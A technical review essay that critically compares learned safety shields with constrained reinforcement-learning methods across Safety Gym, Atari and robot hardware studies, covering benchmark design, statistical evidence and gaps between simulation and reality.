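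In OmniSafe's benchmark, each agent trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. CPO finished under the limit on all six velocity tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on five. On the eight navigation tasks, CPO always finished over the limit, with costs from 28.84 to 48.92, and PPO-Lagrangian finished over it on five. CPO is therefore likely to exceed the limit when a shield study uses it as a baseline on a navigation task.

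OmniSafe's *Case Study* looks at costs during training on four tasks with five seeds. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest rewards of the four methods in one comparison, but their costs swung widely, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. A PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had much smaller cost extremes. The analysis drops data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the plots leave out the worst episodes, which matter most for judging safety.

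PPO-Lagrangian's results on PointGoal1 also vary between studies. With a cost limit of 25, its return was 12.96 ± 6.95 in OmniSafe's benchmark and 22.83 ± 1.85 in the study by Spoor and colleagues, who used the same library. They trained for 3.5 times as long, used 10 seeds and rescaled the cost part of each policy update to match the reward part. The spread in cost was also smaller in their study, at ±0.56 compared with ±34.99, though the two sources may measure it over different sets of episodes. Whether a new method with a return of 17 appears to outperform PPO-Lagrangian therefore depends on which study's result is used as the baseline.

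Goodall and Belardinelli didn't tune their Lagrangian baseline on Safety Gym. They took its settings from *SafeDreamer* (2023), whose simplest Lagrangian variant also trains a policy on predicted futures with an augmented Lagrangian penalty. (Another variant uses the model to plan each action as well, which brings it closer to a shield. The 2024 study doesn't include that variant.)

It is hard to tell how strongly this baseline penalized violations. The multiplier's step size starts at 0.000000005, and the update rule as printed immediately raises it to 1. An agent with 25 violations per 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 8, so its multiplier would then grow by about 7 at every update. If the rule is instead meant to keep the step size below 1, the multiplier would gain less than 0.04 in a million updates, and the baseline would have penalized cost far less than the shielded agents'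 fixed penalty did. The agent's low violation rate after the first million frames suggests that the penalty had some effect, but Goodall and Belardinelli plot only returns and violations, so readers can't check the multiplier.

### Seeds, averages and the choice of measure

The 2023 Atari comparison used one seed per agent. The Safety Gym results, with five seeds, give an idea of how much single runs differ. Their confidence intervals imply that violations on PointGoal1 vary from run to run by roughly a fifth to a third of the mean. Suppose two equally safe agents vary by a quarter of their mean. A gap as large as the shield's lead over the Lagrangian agent in Assault or Enduro, about 25%, would then turn up in the shield's favour by chance about one time in five. The lead of 98% in KungFuMaster would not. (Atari runs may be more or less variable than Safety Gym runs.)

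The Atari returns are also best single episodes, so they don't belong in the same table as the averages that constrained studies usually report.

An average can also hide failures. On CarGoal1, OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian agent meets the cost limit of 25 with an average of 21.72, but its standard deviation is 32.06. Spoor and colleagues warn that individual runs may violate a limit that the method meets on average, and they ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

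The same data can lead to different verdicts. In the ten-million-frame runs on PointGoal1, the shielded agent with the PLPG penalty clearly did better on total training violations, with 17,049 against the Lagrangian agent's 46,153.

Benchmarks of constrained methods usually evaluate the trained policies instead. After the first million frames, the shielded agent averaged about 0.3 violations per 1,000 frames and the Lagrangian agent about 2.4, again assuming that the long runs began like the short ones. Both agents easily meet a limit of 25 violations per episode, so the Lagrangian agent wins on return, 19.74 to 19.45, although that difference is far smaller than either confidence interval. With a limit of 2, the Lagrangian agent fails and the shielded agent wins again.

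### In defence of counting training violations

Shield researchers can reply that shields are meant for the training period, when constrained methods offer few guarantees. Research on constrained methods supports this point. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that the Lagrangian method often violates its constraints during training, and concludes that it may not suit problems where safety in training is crucial. Stooke and colleagues attribute such violations to oscillation of the Lagrange multiplier. OmniSafe's case study also treats safe learning as one of the field's main purposes.

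This is a good reason to report training violations, and the results on PointGoal1 support it. In the first million frames, the Lagrangian agent committed far more violations than its strict limit allowed, even though it had the same world model.

Goodall and Belardinelli write that safety depends entirely on the shield in a shielded method, but on the learned policy in a constrained one. This argument works better for an exact-model shield than for a learned one. Their own shield is learned and unreliable early in training, so safety still depends on convergence, now of the shield's parts rather than the policy.

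All the comparisons in this section were also in simulation, where a robot can enter a hazard 25,000 times without damage. If only the finished policy will run on a real machine, a constrained method that learns from early mistakes may be adequate.

Shields are typically too cautious. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares its new method with earlier ones and reports that off-policy Lagrangian methods oscillate and keep returning to policies with high reward and high risk, while methods that confine the agent to an estimated safe set often become overly cautious and earn little reward. These flaws may be overstated, since the paper proposes an alternative to both kinds of method, but the criticism of safe-set methods fits the Gaussian-process shield on Hopper, where the agent did little more than stand still.

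### A like-for-like test

The studies set up their comparisons very differently. The table lists what each constrained baseline was allowed and what it lacked.

| Study | Constrained baseline and its limit | What the shield had and the baseline lacked | Seeds and budget | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2020 (REVEL) | CPO, limit 1 | Worst-case model and a proven initial shield | 5 seeds; 100,000 to 400,000 steps | Training violations |
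| He and colleagues, 2021 | CPO, limit 5 on grids and 0 on the cliff | World model | 5 seeds; CPO trained 2 or 5 times as long | Training violations and violations per test episode |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2022 (SPICE) | CPO | Formula for the unsafe region, learned dynamics | 9 seeds; runs stopped after 48 hours | Training violations |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023 (Atari) | DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, Safety Gym defaults | Nothing (same world model) | 1 seed; 10 million steps each | Training violations |
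| Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024 (Safety Gym) | DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian, limit 1 on discounted cost | Full-strength penalty from the start | 5 seeds; 1 to 10 million frames each | Training violations |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2025 (ProSh) | Five methods, limit 5 or 10 | No dynamics model on either side | 3 seeds | Episodic cost against the limit |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026 (Gaussian process) | CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, limit 0.01 | Backup policy and invariant set | 5 seeds | Probability of staying safe after training |
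| Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026 (Seaquest) | DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | Nothing (same world model) | 5 seeds | Violations per 10,000 steps |

A fair test wouldn't need a new benchmark. On PointGoal1, for example, it could work as follows:

1. Use one base agent, such as DreamerV3, for every method, with the same observations and the same number of frames, including any random episodes at the start.
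2. Train it in seven versions: without any protection, with a fixed penalty, with a shield, with both, and with a Lagrangian penalty at three cost limits. The limits could be 15 and 40, as Spoor and colleagues suggest, plus one that matches the shielded agent's own violation rate.
3. Tune the multiplier's step size as carefully as the shield's settings, and publish the multiplier's course during training.
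4. Use 10 seeds, and report total training violations, the violation rate over the last 5% of training and the average return over the same period, for each run as well as on average.
5. Evaluate the trained shielded agent with the shield on and with it off.

With 10 seeds, the seven versions need 70 runs, compared with 60 for the main three-task comparison in the 2024 study. The fixed-penalty version would add the comparison missing from that study, and the matched limit would show which method gets a higher return at the same level of safety. Repeating the shielded runs with two or three different tolerances would produce a curve of return against cost for the shield, which could be compared with the Lagrangian curve.

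## What the benchmarks leave out

Even a fair comparison on PointGoal1 would show only which method is safer on that task. Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym's environments as inspired by robotics safety problems, but not as exact simulations of them. Several of the simplifications probably make a shield look better than it would on a real machine, and a few recent studies have removed one of them to test its effect.

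### A label at every step

At every step, Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, plus a total. Ray and colleagues kept these costs out of the reward because designers who fold safety into the reward as a penalty can't check in advance whether the penalty is the right size. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

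A simulator also gives a learned shield perfect training data, whereas on a real robot someone has to label the data. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot arm that has to lift a bag of candy without spilling any. The researchers hand-labeled the camera images that showed failures.

Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work in *WAtcher*. They modified successful demonstrations to cause accidents, ran the modified versions and labeled them from recorded events, such as a collision or a dropped object. This produced 25,434 labeled clips, 7,392 of them risky. A language model reviewed the ambiguous cases, and the team removed any that remained unclear. In an audit, two annotators agreed with the labels on 95.7% of 300 random clips. If people dispute about 4% of the labels, researchers can't use them to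 verify a shield that should fail less than 1% of the time.

### Violations that end nothing

In Safety Gym, hazards have no physical effect, so a robot can drive through one undamaged. Ray and colleagues included hazards alongside vases, pillars and moving objects because each behaves differently and so poses a different challenge.

OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The learned shields tested on the suite learn to avoid violations by experiencing them, and the benchmark allows thousands of violations without penalty.

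*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) includes a test in which a robot's world model learns from a fixed set of recordings that don't show the robot entering the failure zone. To protect the robot, the model has to predict an event missing from its training data. Data from real robots would often have the same gap, since their owners have good reason to prevent the accidents that the model needs to learn from.

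### The same physics in training and test

Ray and colleagues randomized Safety Gym's layouts because agents can succeed on older benchmarks, such as Atari, with little or no ability to generalize. But the physics, including the robot's weight and grip, stays the same throughout training and testing, whereas a real robot's tyres wear down and its load varies.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) varies the physics in four Safety-Gymnasium tasks (Goal, Button, Push and Circle) for the Point and Car robots. At the start of each training episode, the program multiplies gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. If only friction slows a sliding block, multiplying both friction and gravity by 0.3 makes its stopping distance about 11 times longer.

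Constrained methods did much worse when the physics varied. Across six of them on the Point robot, the aggregate return fell from 25.87 with fixed physics to 16.49, and the cost rose from 18.0 to 38.41, even though the agents received the varying factors as an input.

The shield that Kwon and colleagues built infers the physics from recent steps. Suppose a robot's next speed is b₁ × speed + b₂ × thrust. If it coasts at a speed of 1 and slows to 0.9, b₁ must be 0.9. If it starts from rest at a thrust of 1 and reaches 0.2, b₂ must be 0.2. A heavier load would make b₂ smaller. The actual model, a function encoder, replaces speed and thrust with a few functions learned in advance. During an episode, the shield only fits the weights on those functions, the counterparts of b₁ and b₂, so it can adapt without retraining.

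At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, its action goes ahead unchecked.
2. Otherwise, the program draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It calculates how far each predicted state is from danger and subtracts a margin of 2Γ, because the predicted positions of the robot and the hazard may each be off by Γ.
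4. It picks at random from the best candidates that still have a positive score. If there are none, it takes the one with the highest score.

Γ comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the program collects prediction errors without applying the margin. With a failure probability of 2%, the basic formula sets Γ to the second largest of the 100 errors. An adaptive version adjusts Γ as the episode continues. The agent's training also includes a bounded penalty for actions with a high expected cost.

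If the margin holds with the stated probability and some candidate always passes, the proof limits violations to an average of 2% of steps, or 20 per 1,000. That is a weak guarantee on these tasks, because RCPO, a Lagrangian method that Kwon and colleagues used as a baseline, stayed below 2% on five of the eight without a shield.

The other baselines were CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, Saute (the method behind PPO-Saute), CUP (which projects each policy update back towards the cost limit) and USL (which corrects actions using a learned cost critic). All six baselines received the true physics factors. Every agent trained for 2 million steps with three seeds and a cost limit of zero.

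The table gives the return and the percentage of steps with a violation, averaged over the last 20 epochs of training. The shield drew ten candidates per step.

| Task | RCPO | RCPO with penalty and shield | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian with penalty | PPO-Lagrangian with penalty and shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 16.35 / 2.50 | 16.40 / 2.29 | 18.20 / 3.35 | 16.98 / 2.79 | 18.38 / 2.86 |
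| Point Button | 8.97 / 1.69 | 8.22 / 1.98 | 10.83 / 2.94 | 9.69 / 2.44 | 10.18 / 2.87 |
| Point Push | 0.12 / 0.63 | 0.36 / 0.65 | 0.24 / 1.15 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.20 / 0.92 |
| Point Circle | 30.78 / 2.47 | 29.97 / 2.16 | 30.90 / 13.38 | 26.07 / 2.15 | 27.34 / 2.42 |
| Car Goal | 15.64 / 2.23 | 13.65 / 1.84 | 15.85 / 3.36 | 16.41 / 3.60 | 16.87 / 3.79 |
| Car Button | 5.74 / 1.89 | 5.52 / 1.92 | 8.62 / 3.58 | 8.11 / 3.78 | 7.62 / 3.35 |
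| Car Push | −0.09 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.86 | 0.02 / 1.14 | −0.01 / 0.99 | 0.05 / 1.12 |
| Car Circle | 11.83 / 1.58 | 11.61 / 1.44 | 11.48 / 2.57 | 11.42 / 1.74 | 10.15 / 1.01 |

The shielded RCPO agent had a lower cost rate than plain RCPO on four of the eight tasks, although Kwon and colleagues write that their methods consistently achieved lower cost rates. They also tried 5, 20 and 50 candidates per step. Across these three settings and the original one, the shielded agent had the lower rate in 19 of 32 comparisons. They found no consistent effect of the number of candidates, which they attribute to prediction errors that can make the scores wrong. The shield was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it had to infer information that the baselines were given.

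Unlike the 2024 Safety Gym study, the PPO-Lagrangian columns separate the shield's effect from the penalty's. On Point Circle, the penalty alone cut violations from 13.38% to 2.15%, and adding the shield did not lower them further. Across all tasks and candidate counts, adding the shield to the penalty lowered the cost rate in 13 of 32 comparisons. The shield helped most clearly on Car Button and Car Circle, and it raised the rate in every setting on Point Button and both Push tasks. So the penalty probably accounted for much of the reduction in violations, at least with PPO-Lagrangian.

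Kwon and colleagues then tested the agents outside the training range, with factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, running each policy for 100 episodes. They report these results only as plots, which show the agent with both penalty and shield consistently getting a high return and a low cost rate. CPO and Saute kept costs low but lost return, and the other baselines varied widely. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield stayed reliable because keeping away from obstacles makes sense whatever the physics.

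This test is the best evidence so far that a learned shield can cope with changed physics, but it also added two hazards to the Goal, Button and Push layouts, so the plots can't separate the effects of the physics and the extra hazards. Circle could be tested only with high damping because low damping made the simulator unstable.

The cost rates also don't account for collecting the model's training data, which came from 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, run by an already trained PPO policy. On a real robot, those million steps would take place before the shield existed.

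### Visible hazards and quick consequences

Safety Gym's default distance sensor is unrealistic. It computes readings directly from the list of objects instead of tracing rays through the scene, so an obstacle doesn't block the robot's view of a hazard behind it. Ray and colleagues preferred this method because its readings are better behaved for some kinds of object.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a shield working on a compressed state can only distinguish situations that the compression keeps apart. For example, if a full and an empty cup look the same, the shield must either allow some spills or forbid tilting empty cups. A shield calibrated to prevent nearly every spill will forbid tilting either cup, which lowers return. Benchmarks in which every hazard is visible don't show this loss.

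The hazards in the Goal tasks also stay fixed during an episode. Safety Gym has moving objects, called gremlins, but among its standard tasks they appear only in the Button tasks.

In many of these tasks, violations also come soon after the mistakes that cause them. Kwon and colleagues typically look only one or two steps ahead, since longer predictions accumulate errors and take more time. That is enough for a robot that can still turn away at the edge of a hazard, but it would not work for the bouncing ball, which comes to rest about 100 decisions after the last chance to keep it bouncing.

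Slow failures also occur in robotics. Shan and colleagues give the example of a grip that slips a little with each command until the object falls. Their risk detector scores each command and the whole sequence. Without the sequence score, it detected 91.7% of hazards on their test questions instead of 94.3%. Ray and colleagues wanted tasks of varying difficulty so that researchers could iterate quickly on simple ones first, and tasks with quick consequences suit that purpose.

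### Randomness in a deterministic game

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so Giacobbe and Kroening could test an agent exhaustively with 30 runs that differed only in the idle steps at the start. But those runs are not a sample of anything larger, and a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how the agent would act if an enemy appeared half a second later than usual.

Goodall and Belardinelli's Atari tests use sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action and make memorized sequences less useful. But each repeat is independent of the last, so the emulator ignores three new commands in a row only 1.6% of the time (0.25³). A world model can learn this pattern because it stays the same throughout training and testing. A failing motor, by contrast, will probably keep sticking once it starts, and the model's training data may not include that kind of failure.

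### Real sensors, delays and people

A simulator pauses the simulated robot while the shield computes. On the eight tasks, the shield and penalty made Kwon and colleagues' episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run, but this delay didn't affect the robot's movement. Shan and colleagues report that their detector takes 32 milliseconds to score a sequence of commands. An arm moving at 1 metre per second would travel 3.2 centimetres in that time if it didn't stop.

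Researchers have tested several related safety filters on hardware, and Shan and colleagues report the clearest counts. Their policy is a world-action model, a network that generates the robot's next commands and predicts what its cameras will see. Before the robot acts, a separate detector scores the risk of the predicted outcome, and the robot retreats if the risk is too high. They adapted the detector to a UR7e robot arm with 258 human-checked clips, then staged 60 dangerous situations, of which 43 ended in a hazard without the detector and 6 with it.

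That is a large improvement, but a 10% failure rate in 60 trials could reflect a true rate from about 4% to 21%. The researchers also chose the situations, so the result doesn't show how often the arm would cause accidents in ordinary use. In simulation, where the hazards arose from the policy's own behaviour, the detector cut dangerous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) includes a rare test with a sensor fault. A tracking system gave a robot the wrong position. The robot still avoided obstacles because its shield used only the onboard LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. The result supports giving a shield its own sensor, but the test didn't cover a LiDAR fault. With the shield off, the robot succeeded at its task just as often (61.1%) but collided in 27.8% of trials.

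*SHIELD* (2025) tested its safety filter, which uses learned dynamics, near people on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall that weighs about 40 kilograms. A user with a joystick either steered the robot straight at people or let it stand still until someone came too close. The user held the joystick for safety reasons, so the filter wasn't the only protection.

The candy-lifting arm also ran on hardware, with a filter built on a learned world model. The filter guarded against spills by a human operator and two pretrained policies, and the researchers tested it with unfamiliar bags and backgrounds. In all four hardware studies, the shield protected a finished controller or a human operator, not an agent that was still learning. These studies therefore don't show how many violations a learned shield would prevent during training on a real robot, though most of the benchmark studies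 emphasize training violations.

Simulation remains common in newer work. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) tested its shield in a simulator and lists real-robot deployment as "not attempted". Ray and colleagues expected that researchers would eventually have to train agents directly in the real world, partly because interactions with people would be hard to simulate.

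### How little a clean record proves

Some shields finish their tests without a single violation. To see what that shows, suppose the true chance of a violation in an episode is p and the episodes are independent. The chance that N episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^N. The highest p that 95% confidence can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If a shield completes 100 test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 2.95%. A shield that fails in almost 3% of episodes would still pass such a test about one time in 20. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

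The Gaussian-process shield was guaranteed to allow violations in at most 2% of 200-step episodes. Confirming this limit would take 149 episodes without a violation. The LiDAR robot's reported success rate of 61.1% and collision rate of 27.8% fit 11 successes and 5 collisions in 18 trials, though a multiple of 18 trials would also fit. If the shielded robot completed 18 trials without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 15%.

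Small tests also can't rank shields that rarely fail. If one shield fails in 1 of 1,000 episodes and another in 1 of 2,000, neither will fail in a test of 100 episodes each about 86% of the time.

The calculation covers only the policy under test. If a method is trained with three seeds and all three policies are safe, up to 63% of the policies it produces could still be unsafe. With five seeds, the figure is 45%. Each step in an episode also depends on the one before, so 100 episodes of 1,000 steps don't count as 100,000 independent tests.

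The formula also assumes that future episodes resemble the tested ones. A robot could complete any number of episodes on a dry floor without failure, and the formula still wouldn't give an upper bound on its failure rate on a wet floor.

### What newer suites add

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed *GUARD* to cover more robots, tasks and hazards than Safety Gym. Their 72 test settings use eight robots, including arms, a drone and a humanoid. In some tasks, the robot has to chase targets or defend an area against them. Hazards can float in the air, and those called ghosts move slowly towards the robot. Users can choose whether the robot passes through ghosts or collides with them.

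Replacing eight stationary hazards with eight ghosts raised the unconstrained agent's violations for every robot. Zhao and colleagues divide each method's cost by the unconstrained agent's cost. They report that most constrained methods looked safer with ghosts on this measure, and they call these methods resilient to the harder hazards, but the measure can improve while a method's violations rise. If the unconstrained agent's violations doubled from 50 to 100 and a constrained agent's rose from 20 to 30, the constrained agent's score would improve from 0.4 to 0.3 despite 50% more violations.

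*GUARD* gives limited evidence about learned shields because it covers only model-free methods, which Zhao and colleagues chose because they rely on fewer assumptions. Its closest method to a learned shield is a safety layer that uses a linear model to predict how an action will change the cost and corrects unsafe actions by projection. This layer worked well for the drone and a three-joint arm but led to much higher costs on the four-legged Ant, whose movements a linear model describes poorly. Even with a cost limit of zero, violations were hard to eliminate with CPO and the Lagrangian methods.

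In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues added more realistic camera images, tasks with several agents, speed limits and a pair of robotic hands. The table compares the suites with safe-control-gym, a smaller one that *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* presents as a way to test robustness as well as constraints.

| Suite | Robots | Moving hazards | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
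| Safety Gym | Point, Car and a four-legged robot | Gremlins | Layout |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Adds a racing car, Ant, multi-agent robots and robotic hands | Gremlins | Layout, camera scenes |
| GUARD | Eight, including arms, a drone and a humanoid | Ghosts that chase the robot | Layout, number and type of hazards |
| safe-control-gym | Cart-pole and simple quadrotors | – | Disturbances to inputs, states and inertia |

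Only one of the four suites disturbs the physics, and it has the simplest robots. In the suites with the most varied robots, the environments differ in bodies, tasks and obstacles instead. Kwon and colleagues had to modify Safety-Gymnasium to combine varied robots with disturbed physics. Zhao and colleagues plan to add more realistic robot models and contact-rich safety tasks. None of the four suites simulates people working beside the robot.

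### Why simple benchmarks are still useful

In simulation, Kwon and colleagues could give the baselines the exact friction in every episode, which let them check how well their own model inferred it. On data from outside the training range, their model's predictions were nearly as accurate as those of models that received the true factors. On a real floor, researchers would have to estimate the friction first, and they couldn't tell whether an error came from the model or from the estimate.

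Testing is also faster in simulation, and failures cause no physical harm. An episode with Kwon and colleagues' shielded Car Goal agent takes about five seconds to simulate, so 3,000 test episodes take just over four hours on one machine. On a real robot with one-minute episodes, they would take 50 hours without counting resets, and a failure could damage the robot or injure someone.

Simulators can also repeat a situation exactly, whereas nobody can put every object on a physical table back in precisely the same place. Shan and colleagues saved the state of a simulated scene and ran different commands from it, which gave them 101 pairs of test questions, each pair differing only in the robot's planned movement. A detector that judges danger from the scene alone can't get both questions in a pair right if one movement is safe and the other isn't.

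The benchmarks' simplicity also makes a bad result more informative, because a shield that fails with perfect labels, constant friction and visible hazards is unlikely to do better without them.
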